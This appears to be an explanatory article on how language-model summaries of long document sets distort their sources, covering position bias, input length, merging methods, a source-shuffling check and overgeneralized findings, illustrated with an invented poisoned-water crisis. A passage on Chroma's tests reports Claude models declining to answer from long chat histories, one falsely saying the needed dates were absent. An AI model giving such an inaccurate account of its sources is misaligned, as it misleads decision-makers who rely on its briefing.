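# Distortions in language-model summaries of long documents and evidence

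## How language models condense many documents, and what counts as distortion

Text summarization turns a long text, or many texts, into a short one that keeps what matters. People increasingly use large language models for this, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text to predict how a passage continues. A model can reduce hundreds of pages to one, and the person who asked for that page may act on it without opening the originals. The page can differ from the originals in ways that are hard to notice, such as applying a result from one district to a whole country, dropping a "probably", or omitting a warning.

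Researchers study these departures by comparing the summary with its sources, the documents the model received. The departures matter a great deal in a crisis briefing, a short text that condenses many sources for a leader who must decide within hours or days.

### Tokens, windows and new sentences

Before a model can process a text, software splits it into tokens. A token may be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at about three-quarters of a word. The model also generates its answer in tokens, computing each one from the input and the tokens it has already produced.

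The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can handle at once, including the instructions, the documents and the answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and lists a window of one million tokens for current models such as Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The same tutorial distinguishes the text in the window from what the model learned in training, which is stored in its parameters. A sentence in a summary can come from either source, and its wording doesn't show which.

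Older summarization software mostly ranked a document's sentences and copied out the top few, whereas language models write new ones. In *FaithBench*, a collection of model-written summaries with experts' notes on their errors, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) call modern models "very abstractive", meaning that they reword text instead of copying it. Because searching for matching wording was of so little use, they built a tool to highlight source sentences with a similar meaning. Both copied and rewritten sentences can mislead through selection and loss of context, but rewriting can also change the claim itself, since each new sentence could widen a finding or drop a "may".

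### Three ways to handle a large input

Thirty-two reports of 5,000 words each total 160,000 words, or about 213,000 tokens. That fits in a million-token window but slightly exceeds the 200,000-token window of Anthropic's older models.

If all the documents fit in the model's input, the simplest method is to summarize them in one pass. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the user places the documents one after another, separated by a marker such as a row of equals signs, and the model writes a single summary of them all. If the input is too long, some systems return an error, while others cut off the excess text, so the model never receives it.

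Hierarchical merging avoids the cut by summarizing the parts separately and then summarizing the summaries. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for whole books. A text of length L is split into L/C chunks, rounded up, where the chunk length C is smaller than the context window. The model summarizes each chunk, then merges neighbouring summaries repeatedly until one remains. When the input is a set of documents, each can serve as a chunk, and the model can merge the summaries in pairs or all in one step.

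This design has two weaknesses. The model summarizes each report without seeing the others, so if report 20 corrects a figure in report 3, the summary of report 3 will still contain the old figure. The model then merges the summaries without seeing the original reports, so a mistake in a summary looks the same as a fact from a report. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify such errors, and they propose giving the model relevant source passages when it merges.

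Incremental updating keeps one running summary. The model summarizes the first document, then rewrites the summary in light of each later document in turn. Whenever the summary exceeds a set length, the model compresses it. The method is attractive because later documents can correct earlier ones.

The three methods differ in how often they rewrite the same material. Summarizing in one pass rewrites the content of each of the 32 reports once. Merging in pairs rewrites it six times, once for the report's own summary and five times as 32 summaries become 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Incremental updating rewrites the first report's content 32 times and the last report's once. Each rewriting can lose a qualification, and a later step that receives only the summary cannot restore it. Fewer rewritings do not guarantee a better summary, though, and Wan and colleagues found that no method reliably removed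 position bias, the tendency to treat content differently depending on where it appears in the input.

A model may also write a running summary when the user hasn't asked for one. Models now often work as agents that search for and read sources over many steps, and a long search can fill even a very large context window. Anthropic's software can then have the model summarize the session so far and replace the earlier text with that summary. Anthropic calls this compaction and tells users that it "may drop details". A briefing that an agent writes after compaction is based partly on summaries of its sources.

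### One report, two tests and four distortions

Two properties do most of the work in judging a summary. Faithfulness is the degree to which its sources support what it says. Coverage is the degree to which it includes what matters in them. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025) expresses both as fractions:

- Faithfulness = supported facts in the summary ÷ all facts in the summary
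- Coverage = key facts of the source that appear in the summary ÷ all key facts of the source

Here is an invented field report from a city with poisoned tap water:

> Household filters removed the toxin from tap water in 18 of the 20 harbour-district homes that our team tested. The toxin probably came from the Eastside chemical plant. The filters failed in the two homes with low water pressure.

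If each source sentence counts as one key fact, a summary that reads "The toxin probably came from the Eastside chemical plant" has perfect faithfulness, because its only fact is supported, but its coverage is one in three. A summary that repeats all three sentences and adds that the plant has shut down has perfect coverage, but only three of its four facts are supported.

The fractions are less exact than they look. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines a key fact as a short statement of one piece of information with at most two or three entities, such as names or places. Under that rule, the harbour district might count as a separate fact, and the same one-sentence summary would then cover a quarter of the key facts instead of a third. The fractions also give every key fact the same weight, including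 those that affect people's safety.

A third summary is wrong in four ways: "Household filters remove the toxin from tap water. It came from the Eastside chemical plant, which has now shut down."

| Distortion | In the report | In the summary | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralization | Filters worked in 18 of 20 homes in one district | "Household filters remove the toxin" | Filtered water is safe across the city |
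| Dropped hedge | The toxin "probably" came from the plant | "It came from" the plant | The search for other origins can stop |
| Unsupported claim | Nothing about a shutdown | The plant "has now shut down" | The leak is over |
| Omission | Filters failed at low water pressure | Nothing | Filters will work on the top floors of tower blocks |

An overgeneralization states a conclusion more broadly than the source does. This one is a generic statement, an unquantified claim about a whole category. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks uncertainty. A caveat is a stated limit on a finding, such as the missing sentence about water pressure. Omitting that sentence also makes the overgeneralization look safer than it is.

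*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides unsupported claims, which many researchers call hallucinations, into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the document, as "the filters failed in 18 homes" would. Extrinsic hallucinations have no basis in the document, as with the claim about the shutdown.

Standard scoring rules do not treat all four distortions alike. To help human raters, Min and colleagues use two model agents to argue for and against each summary sentence and a third to adjudicate. Under the adjudicator's instructions, a sentence can omit details or use broader terms if it keeps the original information. On a lenient reading, "Household filters remove the toxin" passes. Under the other two agents' instructions, words such as "only" and "most" should match the source in strength, so a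 strict reader could fail the sentence. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) counts "key qualifiers" under coverage, where a missing "probably" might lower the score slightly. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a summary has preserved the scope and certainty of a finding.

### Why the source is the standard

A summary is faithful if its sources support what it states, even if what it states is false. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a passage states that "water has a smell". A summary of that passage stating that water is odorless would contain a hallucination, even though the statement is true.

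A summary should report what its source documents claim, even when the claim is wrong, because people who act on the summary need to know what the sources said. Suppose the field team blames the plant for the toxin, but it came from a ship. A model that wrote "a ship" might be right, but the reader would not learn that the team blames the plant, and so could neither ask the team for its reasons nor treat its other findings with more caution. A model is also badly placed to correct anyone in a fast-moving crisis. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's knowledge from training ends on 30 April 2026, so its information about the harbour would predate the leak. Faithfulness to the documents is also easier to check, since a checker can compare the summary with them this afternoon, whereas the truth about the toxin may take months to establish.

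Some researchers think that a source-only standard is too strict. Bao and colleagues set aside a "benign" class of hallucinations, additions that common knowledge supports and that readers may welcome. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, object that checking against the source alone fails to separate useful background from fabrication, and they let their raters consult credible outside references. Their objection is reasonable for a newspaper reader who needs a technical term explained. A briefing can meet it by labelling outside knowledge. Labelling does not fix another weakness of the source-only standard, which gives a perfect score to an accurate summary of a false report.

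### Why some loss is unavoidable

Condensing the 32 reports to a 500-word page leaves one word for every 320 in the originals, so any writer must leave out most of the facts.

Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that deals with data compression, describes this kind of trade-off. Its central quantity, R(D), is the smallest number of bits that can represent a source with a distortion of D. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) applies the idea to summaries. The procedure is to produce summaries of several lengths, count the share of questions about the document that each leaves unanswered, and plot that share against length. Each summarization method has its own curve, so methods can be compared, but the curves do not show which unanswered questions matter.

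*An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (2019) identifies two ways summaries differ from compressed files. Readers use a summary as it stands, without the decoder that unpacks a compressed file. A summarizer also has to weigh how important information is, not just how likely it is. For example, the filters failed in only two homes out of 20, but those failures may be what a hospital most needs to know about.

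A summary distorts when what it drops or changes would alter a reader's conclusion, so omitting something is not a distortion in itself. Liu and colleagues use a similar test in their rating guidelines, where only summaries that omit nothing that "would change the reader's understanding" can get the top score for informativeness.

*Decision-Focused Summarization* (Hsu and Tan, 2021) defines "decision faithfulness" mathematically. Let X be the full text, X̃ the summary, and f a model that predicts a decision from a text. The summary has decision faithfulness if f(X̃) is close to f(X), meaning that the model predicts nearly the same decision from the summary as from the full text. In the paper's test case, X is a restaurant's first ten reviews and the decision is a forecast of its later rating.

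A summary can distort the reports even if it leads to the same decision. If half of the 32 reports favour evacuating the harbour and half favour keeping people indoors, a page of noncommittal sentences could produce the same undecided verdict as the full set while hiding the split. Hsu and Tan therefore add "decision representativeness", meaning that the range of verdicts suggested by the summary's individual sentences should resemble the range in the full text.

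Their method needs to learn f from many past cases with known outcomes. There are thousands of these for restaurants but very few for poisoned harbours, so in a crisis the test is more useful as a question for a checker than as a formula. The answer also depends on the reader. A prosecutor needs the "probably" in the field report, and an engineer handing out filters needs the sentence about water pressure.

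### What a crisis briefing adds

The harbour report is a single source, and a careful reader could check any summary against it in a minute. A crisis briefing draws on many sources of unequal quality, which may include the field report, a laboratory measurement, a press release from the plant's owner and an anonymous post. A summary that gives each source one plain sentence makes them look equally reliable, even if every sentence is faithful to its source.

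The sources will also contradict one another, which makes it harder to decide whether a summary sentence is supported. Wan and colleagues imagine a five-sentence summary of five documents that do not overlap, with each sentence drawn from a different document. If the whole summary were checked against each document, it would score only 20 percent for faithfulness. They therefore check each sentence against the document that supports it best, so the summary scores as fully faithful. This is sensible when the documents agree, but if the plant's owner denies any leak and six other sources report one, the sentence "There was no leak" also passes, because one document supports it.

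Counting sources does not settle such conflicts either, since six articles may all repeat the same official's claim. Liu and colleagues tell models summarizing news coverage to include both versions of an important disputed fact, with attribution, and forbid "silently adopting the most widely repeated one".

At 250 words a minute, the 32 reports would take almost eleven hours to read, so a leader who must decide tonight will read the summary instead. Readers can see an unsupported claim in the summary and ask for its source, but nothing in the summary prompts them to ask about an omission. Whether omissions are the most damaging distortion depends on how often each kind of distortion occurs and how much it affects the decision.

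## Input order, input length and neglect of the middle

To summarize the 32 harbour reports in one pass, a model has to receive them in some order. That order carries no information about the toxin, so it shouldn't affect the summary, but researchers showed in 2023 that input order could matter a great deal.

### The 2023 result

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The 2,655 questions were real Google search queries. The other passages looked relevant because they were the closest matches a search system could find that did not contain the answer. The researchers moved the answer passage to different places in the list and counted how often the model's reply contained a correct answer.

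With 20 passages, accuracy in percent varied with the place of the answer as follows:

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

The GPT-3.5-Turbo row forms a lopsided U when plotted. At its low point, when the passage containing the answer came tenth, the model did slightly worse than the 56.1 percent it scored with no passages at all.

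Even then, the effect varied between models. Claude-1.3 lost only about four points between its best and worst positions. The curve appeared even with short inputs, since 20 passages came to about 3,000 tokens, under 2 percent of the length of the harbour reports. A larger context window didn't help. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with four times the window scored almost the same as the standard version at every position. Liu and colleagues also tested whether models were treating the passages as search results ranked from best to worst. They shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random, but the U-shaped curve remained.

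### Why a transformer can favour the ends

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes a weighted mix of the tokens' internal representations for every token. Causal masking limits this mix to the token itself and earlier tokens. A residual connection then adds the mix to the token's existing representation instead of replacing it. The model predicts the next word from the last token's representation at the top of the stack, so position bias depends on how much information from each input token reaches that representation.

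Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates how much each input token contributes to the last token's representation in a model with random weights, before any training. In such a model, each token attends equally to itself and every token before it, so token number *i* gives each of them a weight of 1/*i*. With an input of five tokens, the last token holds an even mix of all five after one layer, 20 percent each. In the second layer, it averages five representations that are already mixes. Because the first token is part of all five and the last token is part of only one, the first token's share rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ÷ 5, or 46 percent, and the last token's share falls to 4 percent.

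Residual connections work in the other direction, because they let the last token keep part of itself at every layer. If each layer keeps half of the old representation and takes half from the mix, the same formula gives the U-shape in the bottom row (in rounded percentages):

| Share of the final representation from token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no residual connection | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
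| Two layers, no residual connection | 46 | 26 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Two layers with residual connections | 21 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 36 |

For a very long input, let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the whole, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and let *H* be the number of layers. Without residual connections, the influence of position *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (ln 1/*x*)^(*H*−1) ÷ (*H*−1)!

For one layer, this is flat. For two or more, it grows without limit towards the start, and in a deep network the factorial makes it tiny everywhere else. If each layer takes a share α from attention, residual connections add a spike of size (1−α)^*H* at the last token. They also open paths that skip some layers, which raises the middle a little.

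Chowdhury compared the formula with an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, and their rankings of positions by influence matched almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). The valley remained after training, when the peak was about 1,000 times higher than the lowest point, compared with about 100 times before training.

That evidence comes from one small model, but Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, study trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They add a third force, the positional encodings that mark where each token stands. These often give nearby tokens more weight, which strengthens the bias toward the end of the input. (Chowdhury found that rotary encodings, a common kind, make no difference before training, but the two results are compatible because random weights can't make use of the signal.) The proof by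 Herasimchyk and colleagues assumes that a later token never gives more total weight to the opening stretch of the input than an earlier token does. Real models rarely violate this assumption, and those with rotary encodings did so in about 0.4 percent of checks. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average distance between the predicted and measured curves was 0.09, where 0 is a perfect match. For a version without residual connections, the distance was 0.62.

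These are good results about influence, meaning how strongly a token affects the next predicted word. They don't measure whether a model finds an answer or reports a finding correctly, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work. Their main comparison used inputs of only 256 tokens. Both theories leave out the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, and neither shows that every trained model must have a U-shaped curve.

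Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, slid a ten-word window over texts and directly measured how much each position contributed to the predictions of four older models. The influence of recent words grew with every layer, while the influence of words at the start was weak and faded. Part of this comes from the method, which credits a token's representation at each layer rather than the original word, and at the top layer only the last representation can affect the prediction. The result is still a reason not to assume that models favor the start and end of a text equally.

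The architecture gives a model a default tendency, which training can weaken. *Lost in the Middle* had already prompted attempts to do this. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes further training of Mistral-7B on synthetic questions whose answers could lie in a short segment anywhere in a long input. This greatly reduced the drop in performance on information in the middle. *HELMET* (2024) found a different pattern on longer inputs. In its tests of up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with text near the end, and often did better with the middle than with the start.

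### From answers to summaries

Position bias may be stronger in summaries than in question answering, though the evidence for this is limited. A question such as "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" shares words with the passage that answers it, which helps the model find that passage wherever it appears. A request for a one-page briefing doesn't point to any particular sentence, so the model has to select what matters, and position can influence that selection more.

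Wan and colleagues tested in 2024 whether a document's position in the input affects how accurately models summarize it. They used six datasets. Four (ArXiv, PubMed, MultiNews and MultiXScience) had five documents or sections per example, DiverseSumm had ten news articles, and SummHay had 100 documents totalling about 88,000 words. They used an automatic checker to match each summary sentence to the document that best supported it. They could then check whether sentences about the third document contained more errors than sentences about the first or fifth.

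In the four five-document datasets, most models showed a U-shaped pattern, with summaries more faithful to the first and last documents than to the middle ones, although the Mixtral models mainly favoured the start. DiverseSumm showed a roughly straight trend. On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude were less faithful to the middle documents, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to them.

This part of the study has a weakness. The "documents" in ArXiv and PubMed are sections of a single scientific article, so the middle ones differ in content as well as in position. A methods section may just be harder to summarize than an introduction. The reordering test deals with this better. Wan and colleagues ranked the documents by their similarity to a reference summary, then put the most important ones at the start, in the middle or at the end, and had GPT-4o summarize each arrangement. The faithfulness scores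 were:

| Dataset | Original order | Key documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The paper's abstract reports that models are less faithful when important documents are in the middle. The table supports this for only two of the five datasets, MultiNews and MultiXScience, and the MultiNews differences are small. On ArXiv and PubMed, scores were highest when the important documents were in the middle. The paper also describes the front as a generally good place for important documents, but putting them there did not produce the best score in any row of the table.

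The SummHay row matters most for a crisis briefing, because its input is closest in size to the 32 reports. Moving the key documents from the start to the end of that input raised the score by 21.9 points. Wan and colleagues suspect that models shift their focus towards the end once an input passes a certain length. This fits a separate experiment on PubMed and ArXiv, in which they added documents one at a time and faithfulness fell at first, then began to recover. If they are right, "neglect of everything but the end" describes what happened to the longest inputs in 2024 better than "neglect of the middle" does.

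### Where things stand in 2026

Newer models have lost most of the effect in its original form. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-passage test with 500 questions in each of four languages. They report the gap between a model's best and worst positions:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (small) | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
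| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in 2023 was 22 points. The comparison makes the newer models look somewhat better than they should, because Li and colleagues drew the other 19 passages at random instead of choosing close matches. But a gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and the best of five positions will beat the worst by a few questions through luck alone. Most models' curves still have a slight U-shape, though GPT-5.2's in English is too shallow to be a concern.

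Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering had even flatter curves. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with this reasoning than without it. In 38 percent of them, the version without reasoning had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting passages, which are common in crisis briefings.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, tested much longer inputs and found no middle effect. They filled the input of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with up to 7,000 invented drug measurements, each with its own compound and target codes, and asked for particular values. Accuracy was 100 percent at every size up to 97.5 percent of the model's 200,000-token window, except that one run in five dropped to 97 percent at two of the sizes. But this is the easiest kind of search, because the question contains the exact code of the fact it asks for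 and only one fact matches. Zahn and Chana suggest that such facts may be much easier to retrieve than passages of prose.

*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) is the closest recent test for summaries. It used 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Ma had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders, then measured how close each overview was to each article.

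On BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, the overviews were closer to whichever article came first. Scores for the second and third articles did not differ, so the overviews favored the start of the input rather than both ends. The effect was modest, with position accounting for 4 to 7 percent of the variation in scores. Two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual support, showed no significant effect. The BERTScore result still matters because the prompt explicitly asked the model to represent all sides fairly and the inputs were only three articles long. The scores don't measure whether the overviews would change a reader's view of the dispute.

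The position of information in the input now makes little difference when a strong model answers a specific question, at least in English. In summaries, however, a recent model still favoured its first source, and GPT-4o strongly favoured the last ones when given 100. Neither summary study covers the models that would write a briefing today, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and no single rule about where to put the vital report fits both studies' results.

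### Length is a separate problem

A model may do worse as the input grows even if it treats every position equally. Most tests can't isolate the effect of length, because a longer input usually also makes the task harder. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) kept the task fixed by hiding one sentence in a long text, asking a question about it, and changing only the amount of surrounding text. It tested 18 models at eight input lengths, with the sentence in 11 different positions.

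Position made no notable difference in this test. Length did, for every model. Accuracy fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence had less in common, and faster again when the text contained near misses. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, for example, and the near misses included advice from a college professor. Even one such sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it more. (Models also did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays, which nobody has explained.)

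In a second test, closer to real work, Chroma asked models 306 questions about chat histories, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did markedly better on the short version, and reasoning narrowed but did not close the gap. Claude models often declined to answer from the full history. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the dates it needed were not in the chat. A briefing that incorrectly reports "no information on hospital water supplies" could do more harm than one that doesn't mention hospitals.

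Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages for a model, so it has an interest in showing that long inputs work badly. The models it tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Zahn and Chana's perfect scores at 189,000 tokens do not necessarily contradict Chroma's results, because their questions matched the facts exactly, and Chroma found that the closeness of this match matters. A request such as "Tell the mayor what matters" has no exact match in the documents, and a set of reports about the same leak contains many passages that resemble the relevant ones, such as last night's reading from the same pump. On this evidence, length seems more likely to harm a briefing than a database lookup, although neither study measured summaries.

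The obvious response is to shorten the input. Removing duplicates, page headers and boilerplate loses nothing useful. Leaving out whole reports is riskier, because the person or program selecting them may discard an important one.

### How well the remedies work

Because of causal masking, a model can't see a question that comes after the documents while it is processing them. Putting the question both before and after the documents fixes this. When Liu and colleagues tried it, models became almost perfect at looking up values in a long list of random codes, but their results on the 20-passage test barely changed. Repeating the question adds only one sentence, so there is little reason not to open a briefing prompt with the decision the leader faces.

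Wan and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to focus on the top, middle or bottom documents. Asking for the top or bottom improved faithfulness to documents at those positions. Asking for the middle improved faithfulness to the middle document on ArXiv and DiverseSumm, but on PubMed, faithfulness to the middle document was highest when the prompt asked for a focus on the top. This inconsistency makes focus prompts hard to rely on. They also require the user to know which position needs help, and a user who already knows that a document is vital could ask about it directly.

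In Wan and colleagues' tests, hierarchical merging (summarizing each document separately, then merging the summaries) gave less faithful summaries than the plain one-pass prompt on every dataset, whether the model merged summaries two at a time or all at once. Summarizing each document separately ought to remove position bias, because no document is then in the middle, but the order of the documents still matters at the merging step.

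**Incremental updating** also did worse than the plain prompt on every dataset. On ArXiv, PubMed and DiverseSumm, some middle documents had no summary sentences credited to them. The model tended either to keep the summary of the first document or to replace it with material from the latest one.

In a related experiment on running summaries, Zahn and Chana placed 20 project decisions in a long conversation, such as a retry limit of 7 instead of the usual 3, and had a model summarize it, continue working, and summarize again. The summary kept 91 percent of the decisions after one round, 62 percent after two, and 46 percent after three. The model gave no sign that anything was missing. Repetition may not be the only cause of the loss, because each round also compressed the text more, from 9 times shorter than the original to 31 times shorter. In their other test, a single round that made a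 list of facts 37 times shorter kept only 40 percent of them. The 500-word page on the harbour would be 320 times shorter than its sources.

Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize the documents in every possible order and then merge the results, which might cancel out the biases if each order has its own. The merged summary was less faithful than a single plain summary. The method also quickly becomes impractical, since five documents have 120 possible orders and 32 reports have more than anyone could run.

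These failures all come from one 2024 model, and the researchers did not tune their prompts much. The five-document inputs also fitted easily into the context window, whereas merging is mainly for inputs that don't fit. Still, for 32 reports and a million-token window, the failures are a reason to prefer the simpler method of summarizing everything in one pass with a model that reasons before it writes. The user can then check whether the order of the reports affected the summary.

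### Testing a briefing by shuffling its sources

The check is based partly on Ma's design and needs no special software. Suppose there are five documents: the field report on filters (A), a laboratory measurement (B), the plant owner's press release (C), a hospital's notice (D) and an anonymous post (E).

Before running anything, someone skims each document and writes down the fact in it that would most affect the decision. The model then summarizes the set five times with an identical prompt, in the orders ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD. Each document stands in each place exactly once. The last step is to mark which facts appear in which summary, sorted by where the source stood. An invented result might look like this:

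| Key fact | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: filters fail at low water pressure | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B: toxin above the safe limit at the north pump | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C: owner denies any leak | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| D: hospital has clean water for 12 hours | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| E: possible second leak upriver | no | no | yes | no | no |

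The hospital's fact appears only when its notice comes first or last. This suggests neglect of the middle, but models also vary from run to run on identical input. If the fact appeared in two of the five runs by chance, those would be the runs with the notice first or last one time in ten. Repeating the order ABCDE, in which the hospital's notice is fourth, several times would test this further. If the fact is always missing there and reliably returns when the notice moves to the front, position is the likely cause. Adding the five reversed orders, starting with EDCBA, could also provide stronger evidence. If the fact appeared in four of the ten runs by chance, the notice would be first or last in all four only once in 210 times.

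The anonymous post's claim appeared in only one summary, when the post was in the middle of the input, which suggests ordinary variation. The model may usually omit the claim because it is unconfirmed, and a person should decide whether that is right.

The opening sentences are also worth comparing. If the briefing leads with the hospital in one order and with the owner's denial in another, the emphasis depends on input order rather than importance, and the leader should know that it is arbitrary. The safest way to restore the missing fact is for a person to copy it from the hospital's notice. Asking the model to merge the five summaries would repeat the step that lowered faithfulness in Wan and colleagues' tests.

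The same five runs work for 32 reports after dividing the reports into five blocks of six or seven and rotating the blocks between runs. The total input is a little over a million tokens. Reports within a block keep their relative order, so the test can miss small effects, but it would detect a shift towards the end like the one on SummHay.

Shuffling the input reveals only distortions that depend on order. If the model omits the hospital's fact in all five runs, comparing the summaries won't reveal the omission. It will be detected only because someone read the notice and put the fact on the list.

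## Keeping conclusions as narrow as the evidence

If a model wrote "Household filters remove the toxin from tap water" whatever order the reports came in, shuffling them would not reveal the overgeneralization, which could also pass a lenient faithfulness check. The main evidence on how often models overgeneralize findings comes from summaries of scientific papers, whose authors usually choose the scope of their conclusions with some care.

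### Three ways to widen a finding

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*. The other 600 were summaries of 100 full medical articles. Experts had already summarized the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for clinicians, so the researchers could also compare the models' summaries with human ones.

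Two coders looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in every text. Each corresponds to a shift that a summary can make:

| Shift | In the abstract | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified to generic | Weekly dulaglutide at two stated doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | Dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients (LLaMA 3.3 70B) |
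| Past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more daily premature atrial contractions" | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
| Description to recommendation | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | Communicators "should consider using more formal communication designs" (Claude 2) |

The first shift removes the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and leaves unclear whether the drug works for some young patients or nearly all of them. In the second, changing "did not" to "does not" extends a finding about the people in one trial to coffee drinkers in general, even though the change looks like a matter of style. A recommendation goes further, because it implies that someone has weighed the costs and alternatives. The researchers may have deliberately avoided making one.

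A text counted as "generalized" if it contained at least one such conclusion and as "restricted" if it contained none. The measure therefore doesn't show how many such conclusions a summary contained or how far they went. Agreement with a third coder, who did not know where the summaries came from, was high (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Some cases were still borderline. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet". A summary said the diet "should be considered", and the coders counted this as a shift to recommendation.

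### How often models did it, and in which direction

Over all the models, summaries of abstracts were about twice as likely as the abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion. Strictly, that is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The raw counts are easier to interpret. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 were restricted and 20 generalized. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked the six newer models for a summary, the results were:

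| Model | Restricted abstracts broadened (of 80) | Generalized abstracts narrowed (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) |

The direction of the errors matters more than any single rate. ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed 3. Part of that gap arises because only 20 abstracts had a broad conclusion to narrow, but the model still broadened 60 percent of the narrower conclusions and narrowed only 15 percent of the broad ones. If a model dropped and added limits at random, its errors over 32 reports would partly cancel. When the errors mostly broaden conclusions, they accumulate, and the finished page makes remedies look more widely useful than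 the people who tested them claimed.

Six of the ten models differed significantly from the original abstracts. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not, but that doesn't show that their summaries were faithful. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two percentages in the table are nearly equal, as they would be for a model without a lean. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less clear. Its counts are close to those of ChatGPT-4.5, which Peters and Chin-Yee list among the six. The usual 0.05 threshold falls between the p-values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.064) and ChatGPT-4.5 (0.047), and neither difference would be significant at the stricter 0.025 threshold that the paper sets for this analysis.

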